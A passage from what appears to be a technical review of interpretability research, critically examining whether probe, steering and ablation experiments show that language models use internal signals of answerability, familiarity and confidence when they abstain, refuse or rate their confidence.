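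The word lists also partly determine the cosine of 0.12. Both directions promote "I" and oppose "The", which raises the cosine, but one promotes "It" and the other opposes it, which lowers the cosine. Different lists could give a different value. The researchers used the same lists for all four models, so it isn't very surprising that the cosines were similar. The cosine was also nearly the same before and after instruction tuning (0.1197 and 0.1200), but this shows only that tuning barely changed the relevant rows of the output matrix.

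Galeone and colleagues reply that the mean difference uses no chosen words and still doesn't align with refusal. But they built the refusal direction from words in both comparisons. A fairer test would be to derive that direction from hidden states too, by comparing invented things the model declined to discuss with those it made up answers about. Without that test, the low cosine might only mean that a direction promoting words like "cannot" differs from whatever makes the model decline.

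The paper's steering results also fit poorly with its title. In one test on 20 invented things, Gemma declined to answer about 12 without a push, 17 with a push along the word-based detection direction, and 16 with a push along the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to it. The difference between 16 and 17 is too small to matter with so few questions, but the detection direction did no worse. On a larger set, pushing along the detection direction lowered the rate of made-up answers from about 70 per cent to 40, without making the model decline any questions about real things.

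They then rotated the detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal and tried it on harder questions. The model declined 73 per cent of questions about obviously invented things, up from 40 per cent, and 60 per cent of those about subtler inventions, up from 13 per cent. It wrongly declined one of 55 questions about real things. This is a useful result for steering, but they report no results for the unrotated directions on these questions, so the rotation may have contributed nothing.

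Galeone and colleagues also tried removing parts of the signal. Switching off the 500 neurons at layer 15 that best distinguished invented from real things didn't change Gemma's behaviour. After they deleted the hidden state's component along the detection direction, Gemma still predicted "Nor", the start of "Norlandia", as its next token with almost the same probability. They infer that the output mapping doesn't respond to the detection signal. But they didn't report how often Gemma declined after this deletion, and at least one other direction still separated invented from real things almost perfectly. Erasing the difference between the two class means and then having Gemma generate full replies would be a much better test of whether it uses the signal.

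Galeone and colleagues acknowledge that the angle doesn't predict whether a behaviour is steerable. When they built the fence-detecting direction from hidden states, it too was nearly perpendicular to the direction that removed the fences. Llama 3.2 1B declined every prompt about an invented thing despite a similar angle, and they accept that some signal must reach its output by a route their directions miss. The mean-difference result still holds, because a direction that separated the two groups perfectly pushed behaviour the wrong way. The effect of steering therefore can't be inferred from a probe's AUROC, but this leaves open whether Gemma uses the information that Norlandia is unfamiliar.

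### The best probe and the best push

Detecting and steering directions may differ simply because a probe's weights cancel noise as well as pick up the signal, rather than because the model has separate faculties for each. In the two-dimensional erasure example, right and wrong answers differ along (1, 0), but the best probe has weights proportional to (1, −0.8) because it also corrects for question length.

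Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two kinds in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. With c as the difference between the class means and Σ as the covariance within the classes, the range is

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹c, scaled to length 1

When λ is small, the direction corrects heavily for noise. As λ grows, the direction approaches c. Sadeghi and Becker compared all the directions at strengths that changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, so that no direction would appear more effective just because it disturbed the model more.

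In all three models, the best steering direction for both truthfulness and sentiment was closer to c than the best probe was. This also held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.97, but pushing along them moved the model towards the true answer 21 to 64 per cent as much as pushing along c.

This is some evidence about how later layers read the hidden state. If they weighted it exactly as the probe does, the probe's direction would be the most efficient to push along. But pushing along it had less effect on truthfulness, even though the limit on side effects allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. A formula that counts only the part of the push along c predicted the shape of the steering curves well, with correlations from 0.91 to 1.00. It underestimated some effects, especially in Gemma, so the other parts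 of a push must sometimes matter too.

The size of the gap depends on the set-up. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as c, and an intermediate direction did 27 to 56 per cent better. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering, that advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. When they did the same for truthfulness in Gemma, a direction near the best probe steered 1.3 times as well as c, mainly because c became much less effective. They measured truthfulness by how strongly the model preferred the true answer, and this preference can shift without changing the answer the model gives.

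Reading and steering can differ in their best layer as well as their best direction. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, studied emotion in three models that take text, sound and images. The table gives the layers where probes read emotion best and the layers where steering most changed the emotional tone of replies.

| Model | Layers | Best for probing | Best for steering | Gap |
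|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 | 7 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 9 |

Wang and colleagues added a joy direction at layer 27 of Qwen, its last layer (they number layers from 0). This raised the joy score of replies by 0.02, no more than adding a random direction did. That is expected, because no layers remained to act on the change. They report that steering at earlier layers was about 26 times as strong, but that figure compares steering at four layers with steering at one. Steering at layer 18 alone raised the score by 0.15, about seven times as much as at layer 27, and even that ratio is unreliable because the effect at layer 27 could be zero.

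The MiniCPM result is weaker still. Pushing at four of its layers had no clear effect (0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.06 to 0.12), so its "best" steering layer may be barely better than the others. The Qwen and Phi-4 results are a good reason not to choose a layer by probe accuracy alone. But the best layer for steering need not be where the model uses the signal either, since a push can work at a layer where natural differences along the direction are too small to matter.

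### Adding a removal check

In a 2026 forum post, an independent researcher proposes a third step for validating probes. Besides checking that a direction detects a behaviour and that adding it steers the behaviour, developers should check that projecting it out changes the behaviour. The researcher calls this third check "silencing" and tried it on refusals and on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The directions came from either the difference between class means or logistic regression.

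| Model and behaviour | Silenced by removing the mean difference? | Silenced by removing the logistic-regression direction? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | yes | yes |
| Gemma 2, refusal | no, the rate rose by 3 points | yes |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | yes | no |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | no | no at three of four checkpoints |

The author reports that steering worked in every case and that each direction detected its behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91. However, the results also list an AUROC of 0.49 for the mean difference on Mistral. Removing the directions gave a different result from steering in about half of the cases.

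The proposed explanation is that the mean difference can pick up something that accompanies the behaviour without causing it, such as formality or sentence length. Projecting it out then removes the formality but leaves most of what drives the behaviour. To detect this, the author removes the direction along which examples vary most within each class, recomputes the mean difference, and measures its cosine with the original. The procedure keeps the original direction if the cosine is at least 0.80 and otherwise uses the corrected one. It then projects the chosen direction out at every token, and accepts it only if the behaviour changes in the expected way and the 95 per cent interval for the change excludes zero. In Gemma 2, projecting out the corrected direction lowered the refusal rate by 17 points.

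The procedure accepted a direction in 17 of 22 tests and raised an alarm in the other five, which the author counts as correct every time. But the author chose the 0.80 threshold using the same data and is least confident that it would carry over to other behaviours.

Adding a removal test is right, but this version is fairly weak. The author reasons that if projecting out a direction changes nothing, the model wasn't using it, but the model may have copies of the same information along other directions. The author acknowledges that later layers may rebuild what was removed. The proposal also measures only the overall rate of a behaviour and doesn't compare the change with the effect of random removals, so a direction could pass the test without influencing which questions the model declines.

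## Whether models abstain because of an internal confidence signal

The most direct removal test for abstention erased information about whether a question was answerable, not whether the model's answer was correct. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports this test for reading comprehension, where a model receives a passage and a question that the passage may not answer. The test used Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model that is now several generations old.

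Researchers recorded Flan-UL2's last-layer hidden state at the first token of its reply to 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions. They fitted LEACE, a linear concept eraser, to these states to remove information about answerability. On test questions, they applied the eraser only at the first generation step and checked whether the model tried to answer. They measured the F1 score for declining, which is high only if the model declines most unanswerable questions and few answerable ones. Erasure lowered it from 50.1 to 31.2. When they counted a question as declined if any of the model's leading candidate replies declined it, the score fell from 65.4 to 32.7.

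Slobodkin and colleagues conclude that the erased information influences the model's behaviour. F1 alone can't show whether the model became less selective or just less willing to decline, but their other scores help. The share of exactly right replies fell from 60.2 to 50.2 per cent over all questions, and from 87.1 to 82.0 per cent over the answerable half. Declining is the right reply to an unanswerable question, so these figures imply roughly the following rates:

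| | Declines unanswerable questions | Declines answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 33% | 1% or less |
| Answerability erased | 18% | about 1% or less |

The erasure nearly halved the abstentions, but almost all of those that remained were still on unanswerable questions. An edit that made Flan-UL2 less likely to decline any question could have had the same effect. The remaining difference between the groups doesn't contradict LEACE's guarantee, since a word used to decline can still score highest more often in one group when the average scores are equal. The eraser also didn't edit later tokens, so a reply could begin with an ordinary word like "The" and go on to decline.

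Another problem is that an edit to the last layer can only change how the output matrix converts the hidden state into a word. By then, whether the reply opens with a refusal is almost determined, so the eraser may have removed the decision to decline instead of the information behind it. The main text also reports no control that removes random directions, and the five-point loss on answerable questions suggests some general damage. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that Flan-UL2's first word depended on this difference between hidden states, but it provides little evidence about whether earlier layers used a judgement of answerability.

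Later work on answerability has mostly used steering. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) reports that steering along a difference between class means makes models abstain. But the method selects this direction partly for how well it steers the model, so some of the success is a result of that selection.

### A hint in the prompt

Slobodkin and colleagues got a much larger effect without directly editing the hidden states. They added an instruction about what to do if a question could not be answered, and compared the models' behaviour with probes trained on the last layer. The table gives F1 scores on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

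| Model | Model declines, plain prompt | Model declines, with hint | Probe, plain prompt | Probe, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 5.7 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 86.2 |
| Flan-UL2 | 13.8 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 87.9 |
| OPT-IML | 21.8 | 85.3 | 85.5 | 86.2 |

The hint raised Flan-T5's score by 80 points, while the probe's score hardly moved. Across all three models and three datasets, the hint improved the models' behaviour by at least 37 points and changed the probe's score by about a point or less in eight of nine cases. Answerability was about as easy to decode when the models failed to decline as when they declined correctly, which suggests that whether they use this information depends heavily on the prompt. The hint also lowered the models' F1 on answerable questions by an average of 8.3 per cent.

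The hinted models may have declined based on information other than what the probe read. Slobodkin and colleagues erased the answerability information only under the plain prompt, where Flan-UL2 seldom declined. The hinted prompt would have been a better test, because the model correctly abstained far more often under it and a drop would have been easier to detect.

Newer models show a similar gap between what a probe can read and what the model does. *You Only Pass Once* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) scored hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B along the direction of the difference between contexts that contained the answer and contexts that did not, and made the right decision about whether to abstain 83 per cent of the time. The method lost under three points on average on datasets it had not been fitted to, and still did better than asking the model whether the context was sufficient. *Answering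 the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that models trained to reason before they answer showed signs of recognising in their written reasoning that a question was unanswerable, but answered anyway. The paper's remedy is a probe that monitors the reasoning and intervenes when it predicts that the question is unanswerable.

### Where the information gets lost

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tried to find out why models answer such questions. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three benchmarks, and measured each model's leaning just before its first word:

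margin = highest logit of a token that begins an answer − highest logit of a token that begins an abstention

A positive margin favours answering, and the margin's sign matched the full reply in 97.6 per cent of cases. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive for 27 per cent of the unanswerable ones.

The AUROC doesn't establish Nguyen and colleagues' claim that this is a failure of control, not of knowledge. It would be well above 0.5 even if a model carried a strong signal on the unanswerable questions it declines and none on the 27 per cent it answers. Slobodkin and colleagues have some evidence that models carry a weaker signal on the unanswerable questions they answer. In plots of the hidden states, those questions lay between the answerable questions and the ones that the models declined.

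Nguyen and colleagues also offer better evidence. The residual stream is a sum, so they could split the margin into a contribution from each attention head and MLP. They gave each component an adjustable gate and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They kept the components whose gates stayed open despite pressure to close, or closed despite pressure to open. These were a median of 5.2 per cent of the network. The components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining acted later and often did not outweigh them.

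A small classifier given the activations of these components was 12.2 points more accurate than the margin at deciding when to abstain. This suggests that the components carry information about answerability that is partly lost when the model adds up their contributions. However, some of the gain may come from a better cut-off, because the classifier learned its cut-off from labelled examples while the margin's is fixed at zero.

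### Four phases of abstention

The most thorough study of abstention is *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026). It concerns uncertainty about facts, and every question had a right answer among its options. The main experiments tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 four-option questions.

In Phase 1, the models had to choose one of the four options. Kumaran and colleagues recorded output confidence, which they calibrated by dividing the logits by a constant fitted on other questions. They also showed each model its own answer in a separate run and asked for its stated confidence. Neither prompt mentioned abstention, so neither measure could reflect a prior decision to abstain.

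In Phase 2, they added a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o chose it on 56.6 per cent of questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1 per cent, up from 63.7 in Phase 1. They then modelled the log-odds of abstaining as

log-odds = β₀ + β₁ × Phase 1 confidence + β₂ × difficulty

where difficulty was how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs with the options in different orders. Confidence was by far the best single predictor. On a scale of fit from 0 to 1, it scored 0.106, compared with 0.019 for difficulty, 0.017 for features of the question's wording and topic, and 0.005 for how easily a search could find relevant text. The model predicts that GPT-4o is as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence is 77 per cent.

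Output confidence predicts abstention better than these alternatives, but 0.106 is still a loose fit and leaves room for other influences. Option 5 is also hard to interpret because the prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer among the options. A model could therefore choose 5 because all four answers looked wrong, not because it was unsure which was right.

Phase 3 was the steering experiment, on Gemma 3 27B. Kumaran and colleagues computed the following margin for Phase 2 questions that Gemma had answered correctly:

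m = highest probability of a real option − probability of abstaining

The steering vector was the difference between Gemma's average hidden state at the last prompt token over 25 questions with a high m and its average over 25 questions with a low m. Adding or subtracting this vector on 500 other questions, at strengths of up to 6 per cent of the hidden state's length, changed how often Gemma abstained. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2 per cent of questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 per cent, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0 per cent.

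In Phase 4, the prompt instead told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold T, which ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. GPT-4o abstained more as T rose, and Phase 1 confidence still helped to predict which questions it declined. Adding that confidence to a statistical model that contained only the threshold raised the fit from 0.105 to 0.241. But GPT-4o did not follow the instruction literally. At a confidence of 80 per cent, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when T was about 46 per cent, although the instruction called for abstaining only when T was above 80 per cent.

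The relative weight of confidence and threshold varied between models. One extra point of confidence offset 1.80 points of threshold in GPT-4o, 1.49 in Qwen, 1.05 in DeepSeek and 0.66 in Gemma. With the original prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5 per cent of questions until the threshold reached 80. The experimenters tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100. Here too, whether a model acts on its confidence seems to depend on the prompt's wording. Phase 4 manipulated the threshold but not confidence, so it shows that instructions can change the abstention policy, but its evidence about the role of confidence is only correlational.

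### What the steering vector carried

The causal claim therefore rests on Phase 3. Kumaran and colleagues supported it with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an intervention's effect passes through a given intermediate quantity. They considered two such quantities, or mediators:

M₁ = change in the highest probability of a real option − change in the probability of abstaining

M₂ = change in the predicted chance of abstaining at a fixed answer confidence

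M₁ is meant to capture redistributed confidence and M₂ a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. With X as the strength of the push, the analysis fits

M₁ = a₁X, M₂ = a₂X, log-odds of abstaining = c′X + b₁M₁ + b₂M₂

The effect through M₁ is a₁b₁, and its share is a₁b₁/c, where c is the effect of X when the mediators are left out.

| Route | Effect on the log-odds of abstaining | Share of the total |
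|---|---|---|
| Redistributed confidence, a₁b₁ | −0.55 | 67% |
| Changed policy, a₂b₂ | −0.22 | 26% |
| Direct effect, c′ | −0.32 | 39% |
| Total, c | −0.82 | |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because effects on log-odds don't sum exactly, as Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge. Controlling for question difficulty raised the first share to about 71 per cent.

But M₁ is almost the same thing as the outcome. M₁ is the steered value of m minus the unsteered value, and Gemma always picked the likeliest option, so it abstained exactly when m was below zero. Adding M₁ to a question's original m is therefore enough to determine whether Gemma abstained. A vector that only made the token "5" more likely would also appear to work mainly through "redistributed confidence". The 67 per cent is thus little evidence that a representation of confidence, rather than a readiness to choose option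 5, produced the effect.

The steering vector may also partly encode the decision itself, because it contrasts cases where Gemma nearly abstained with cases where it clearly preferred to answer. In the high-margin group, Gemma gave its answer an average probability of 0.64 and abstention 0.12. In the low-margin group, the averages were 0.29 and 0.27. Kumaran and colleagues wanted a vector from the setting in which the model decides whether to abstain. A vector built from Phase 1 hidden states, using only Phase 1 confidence, would have been easier to interpret because the model did not yet have the option to abstain.

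*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) partly answers this objection. A model first answered and stated its confidence, and only later learned that it could withdraw the answer and reply "I don't know". Kumaran derived a direction for stated confidence from hidden states recorded before the model saw the abstention prompt. Steering Gemma 4 along this direction still shifted its later abstentions, so the effect is less likely to come only from a preference for a particular option token.

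Neither the preprint by Kumaran and colleagues nor its supplement reports steering with random vectors. General damage to the model is still an unlikely explanation, because opposite pushes had opposite effects and the abstention rate changed steadily with strength. But testing random vectors of the same length would show how unusual a swing of 59.5 points is. The preprint and supplement also don't express the pushes as a multiple of the natural difference between high- and low-confidence questions, so it is hard to tell whether ordinary questions ever move Gemma's hidden states this far.

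Steering also did little to change how well Gemma chose which questions to decline. Under the strongest low-confidence push, Gemma answered a third of the questions and got 59.2 per cent of those right. Under the strongest high-confidence push, it answered 93 per cent and got 53.7 per cent right. Declining nearly ten times as often raised its accuracy on the questions it answered by only 5.5 points. The vector controls how readily Gemma abstains, but this doesn't show that it determines which questions Gemma declines.

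A removal test in the same set-up could address this. The experimenter would erase Phase 1 confidence from the Phase 2 hidden states at several layers around 31, where steering worked best, and check whether Gemma still abstained mostly on its low-confidence questions. Erasing the existing steering vector's direction would be a good positive control.

### Correctness adds almost nothing

In a supplementary analysis, Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma's Phase 1 hidden states, at the last token before the answer, to predict whether the answer was correct. After they removed the part of the probe's score that output confidence and stated confidence explained, the remainder predicted abstention in Phase 2 little better than chance (AUROC 0.51).

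The figure would probably be higher if Gemma had private information about its errors and acted on it. But the probe predicted correctness weakly, with an AUROC of 0.59, so there may have been little for the test to detect. A model with a stronger correctness signal could give a different result. The analysis is also correlational and does not rule out that Gemma uses whatever correctness information its two confidence measures contain.

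After Kumaran and colleagues controlled for both confidence measures, a probe of the hidden states could still predict Gemma's Phase 2 abstentions with an AUROC of 0.77. Controlling for the full set of option probabilities, or for difficulty, wording and topic, lowered this only to 0.75. They don't know what information the probe detected. The same kind of probe reached only 0.62 at the end of the question, so the information arose mostly after Gemma had read the options. Because Phase 1 offered no way to abstain, the information cannot simply be a decision to choose option 5.

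The results for stated confidence also show that a model's tendency to abstain can follow an internal evaluation that has little to do with whether the answer is right. In Gemma, stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.53, against 0.63 for output confidence), but it predicted abstention slightly better than output confidence did. In all four models, the two measures together predicted abstention better than either did alone.

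Kumaran's later study found this pattern in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, but the difference ranged from only 3 to 22 points. In Gemma, the direction that separated cases where the model later abstained from cases where it later committed to an answer was roughly perpendicular to the direction that separated right answers from wrong ones. The angle proves little by itself, but together with the weak link between abstention and error, it is a reason not to assume that a probe for correctness also detects the decision to abstain.

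### "I don't know" before the first word

Some results seem to link correctness and abstention more closely. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) read the hidden state at the end of a question, before the model generated anything. Their probe was the difference between the mean state for questions the model went on to answer correctly and the mean state for questions it got wrong. They trained it on trivia questions for each of six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

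On new trivia questions, the probes predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.83. In five of the six models, a classifier given only a numerical summary of the question's text did better. But the probes transferred better to most other kinds of factual question. On questions about which country a city is in, for example, the probes scored between 0.73 and 0.88, while the text classifiers scored between 0.66 and 0.71. Neither worked well on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.60.

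Some of the models occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt urged them to answer in a fixed format. The probe gave these questions low scores, lower than those for questions the models attempted and got wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction could be read as confidence, with the model replying "I don't know" only when confidence is very low. The hidden state comes before the reply, so it could influence what the model says.

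However, they counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they trained the probe. The mean for wrong answers therefore included hidden states from just before abstentions, so the probe may have partly learned to detect those. Training it only on attempted answers and then checking where the abstentions fall would be a fairer test. They also didn't intervene on the direction, so the probe's scores and the abstentions could share a cause. For one model, the correct answers with the highest scores were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. A model might know more about famous people and also be less likely to say "I don't know" about them.

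### Recognising a name

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gives causal evidence that an internal recognition signal affects whether a model abstains. The study used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Some of these directions indicate whether the model recognises a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. Manipulating them changed how often a chat model declined to answer.

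Ferrando and colleagues used autoencoders for the base model, which had no chat training, so they suggest that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. They also found that the directions disrupt the attention of later heads, which may explain the mechanism's effect. These heads normally carry facts about the named thing to the final token, where the model produces its reply.

This is stronger evidence of use than a correlation between a probe's score and "I don't know" responses. But the model is using name recognition here, which only correlates with correctness. A model can recognise Darwin's name without being able to give the year he bought a particular house. If recognition alone determined whether it abstained, it would give a made-up year. Nguyen and colleagues describe earlier research that traces some made-up answers to misfires of such recognition mechanisms.

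Questions about obscure facts in the lives of famous people could separate recognition from a finer judgement of whether the model knows the answer. The model would recognise all the names but get only some of the facts right. If it abstained more often on the questions it would otherwise get wrong, and erasing the recognition directions didn't change that difference, something other than recognition would have to be causing it. Erasing a correctness signal on the same questions would then be a much cleaner test of whether the model uses that signal to abstain than any of these studies has run.

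## Whether hedging and stated confidence draw on the decoded signal

A model can express doubt about its answer by rating its confidence when asked or by hedging in its own words. Researchers have tested ratings more thoroughly than hedges. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) intervened on the 62-layer model Gemma 3 27B while it rated its confidence in its answers to trivia questions.

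The study tested two hypotheses. Under the first, called just-in-time computation, the model computes its confidence only when asked, by looking back at the question and the answer. Under the second, called cached retrieval, the model evaluates an answer while writing it, stores the result in a hidden state, and retrieves it when asked.

The prompt contained the question, Gemma's earlier answer and a newline, followed by a request to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ended in a colon, after which Gemma gave its rating. The newline comes before the request, so its hidden state cannot reflect the request. If the rating depends on that hidden state, Gemma must have stored something relevant to its confidence before the request.

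The experiments can show that Gemma evaluates an answer as it reads it, before any request for a rating, but they are weaker evidence that it does so while writing. Kumaran and colleagues say that reading an answer back gives the same hidden state as writing it, but this is true only if the preceding text is identical, and here it differed. Gemma first answered under a prompt that began with the confidence instructions, while the rating prompt began by announcing an answer that Gemma had given before.

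### Interventions at the newline

The researchers built a steering vector from 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 it had rated "No chance", subtracting the second group's average hidden state from the first's. All 50 answers were right, so the vector reflects stated confidence and not correctness. On 200 other questions, adding the vector at the newline raised Gemma's ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect peaked at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the newline.

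This order fits cached retrieval, but the patching experiment is better evidence than steering because it used hidden states that Gemma itself produced. The researchers took 200 answers that Gemma had given high confidence ratings and replaced the initial vectors of the answer tokens with averages from other trials. Gemma then chose the lowest confidence class. Restoring the original hidden state at the newline, in layer 25 alone, recovered 24.3 per cent of the lost confidence. Restoring it at the next token recovered none (−1.4 per cent). Restoring it at the final colon in late layers recovered almost all the lost confidence, as expected, because the model's output is read from that position.

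Mean ablation is the closest of these interventions to a removal test. In 400 trials, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the newline's hidden state with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. This only partially disrupted Gemma's ratings, with the largest effect at layer 25. Ablating the next token had no effect. One reason the disruption was partial is that they ablated one layer at a time, so later layers could copy the information from the answer tokens to the newline again. Other tokens may also carry the information, and self-repair may hide some of the damage.

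Ablation also can't show which part of the hidden state mattered. The state at the newline may encode both the answer and an evaluation of it, and losing either could change the rating.

### Swapping states between questions

To separate confidence from the content of the answer, the researchers copied the newline's hidden state from one question, the donor, into another, the recipient. Each recipient, whether high-confidence or low-confidence, received a state from a high-confidence donor in one run and from a low-confidence donor in another. There were 400 recipients of each kind, but the low-confidence ones came from a pool of 221, so some appeared more than once. Donors and recipients had questions and answers of similar length.

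Both donors bring in the content of an unrelated question, so the two swaps should cause about the same general disruption. Comparing them on the same recipients cancels that disruption and leaves the effect of the donor's confidence level. The recipient's rating moved towards the donor's, most strongly around layer 26. If the newline had held only the content of the answer, the swap should not have moved the rating in that direction.

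The swap still can't isolate confidence from everything that accompanies it. For example, high-confidence donors may more often concern famous people, and the copied state may carry information about fame. Matching donors on topic and the subject's fame would test this.

Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether their edits produced unnatural hidden states. They measured the cosine between edited and original states and the ratio of their lengths, and compared both with the values for pairs of ordinary trials. They report that every edit stayed within the natural range, but by their own figures the stronger steering did not. At the newline, the middle 90 per cent of natural pairs had cosines between 0.998 and 1.000, while the stronger steering gave 0.992 and 0.994. It turned the hidden state by six or seven degrees, whereas most natural pairs are less than four degrees apart. The weaker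 steering stayed within the range at 0.999, as did patching and mean ablation.

The check is also not very sensitive. If the hidden states for two unrelated questions typically have a cosine similarity above 0.998, they consist mostly of a component that all questions share, and whatever separates high from low confidence barely affects the cosine. Subtracting the average hidden state first would make the comparison more sensitive. Equally large edits at the next token had no effect, which is better evidence against general damage.

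### Tracing the route to the rating

Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so zeroing a later token's attention to an earlier one cuts that route. The researchers cut different routes and counted how often the first token of Gemma's rating changed. They also used a shorter prompt, which asked for a single digit from 0 to 9 and had far fewer tokens between the newline and the final colon.

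| Prompt | Route cut | Ratings changed, % |
|---|---|---|
| Ten classes | Final colon to question and answer | about 10 |
| Ten classes | All later tokens to the newline | 20 |
| Ten classes | All later tokens to the last answer token | 50 |
| Ten classes | The same, but the newline can still read it | 20 |
| Ten classes | All later tokens to the whole answer | 70 |
| Ten classes | The same, but the newline can still read it | 40 |
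| Single digit | Final colon to the token after the newline (control) | about 10 |
| Single digit | Final colon to question and answer | about 10 |
| Single digit | Final colon to the newline | about 21 |
| Single digit | Newline to the answer | about 20 |

With the short prompt, cutting the newline off from the answer had the largest effect at layers 22 to 28, and cutting the final colon off from the newline had the largest effect at layers 30 to 36. Information about confidence therefore seems to pass from the answer to the newline and then to the colon. Cutting the colon off from the question and the answer had no more effect than the control.

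Kumaran and colleagues conclude that this rules out just-in-time computation, and it does rule out the version in which confidence is computed from scratch at the final colon. But the ten-class prompt has more than a hundred tokens between the newline and the colon, and these could also attend to the answer after the request. Even when the newline could still attend to the whole answer, 40 per cent of ratings changed, so other tokens probably contribute. Kumaran and colleagues regard cached retrieval as the main route but not the only one.

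The results mostly carried over to Qwen 2.5 7B and to mathematics questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the swaps produced only a statistically nonsignificant trend. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers, patching and swapping at the newline worked, but ablating the newline had no more effect than ablating the next token. Probes could also decode stated confidence from the written reasoning, increasingly well towards its end, so the information could probably reach the final colon from there. A tester who ran only the ablation might have concluded that Magistral doesn't use the information at the newline.

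The study also found information that linear probes can decode but the model doesn't seem to use. The probes could predict both correctness and stated confidence from the token after the newline, but none of the interventions at that token had an effect.

Steering, patching and ablation at the colon just before the answer didn't affect Gemma's ratings, and a probe there explained only about 20 per cent of the variance in stated confidence, compared with about 75 per cent at the newline. Probes that predict correctness before a model answers read their signal from a similar position. Gemma's ratings seem to depend on an evaluation it computes after the answer, so a pre-answer probe may detect something that has little effect on those ratings.

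### Whether ratings repeat token probabilities

A model could produce a rating simply by reporting how probable its answer tokens were. To test this, the researchers used variance partitioning. They predicted stated confidence from the answer's token probabilities alone, and then from the probabilities together with the newline's hidden state. With R² as the share of variance that a regression explains on held-out trials,

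unique share of the hidden state = R²(both) − R²(token probabilities)

Six summaries of the token probabilities, including the average, lowest and first-token log-probabilities, together explained 10 per cent of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence. Adding the hidden state at layer 40 explained a further 38 per cent. Gemma's ratings therefore reflect more than the probabilities of the tokens it wrote.

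The 38 per cent needs cautious interpretation for two reasons. The regressions were linear, so a hidden state could appear to add information when it only supplied a nonlinear function of the same probabilities, like the squared confidence in the earlier example about probes. The six summaries also covered only the tokens Gemma chose, not the probabilities of competing answers.

The information that Gemma's ratings add to token probabilities also might not be about correctness. The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability, so the added information doesn't make them better than log-probability at identifying errors.

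### Correctness or readiness to commit

Kumaran's later single-author study examines what the ratings do track. The models rated their answers before learning that they could withdraw them, so Kumaran could compare how well each confidence measure predicted, on the same questions, whether the answer was right and whether the model later withdrew it. The table covers four models answering without written reasoning on two multiple-choice benchmarks. The last column is the AUROC for withdrawal minus the AUROC for correctness.

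| Confidence measure | AUROC for correctness | Withdrawal minus correctness, range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, ten classes | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.05 to 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Output confidence, calibrated | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to 0.14 | 0.02 |

The median for the 0-to-100 scale excludes one case where Gemma 4 almost always answered 100. In four reasoning models, too, stated confidence predicted withdrawal better than correctness in 15 of 16 model-benchmark combinations.

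This difference alone doesn't show that stated confidence tracks something other than correctness. Suppose a model imperfectly estimates its chance of being right and withdraws every answer it rates below 50 per cent. Its ratings would predict withdrawal with an AUROC of 1, but might predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.65.

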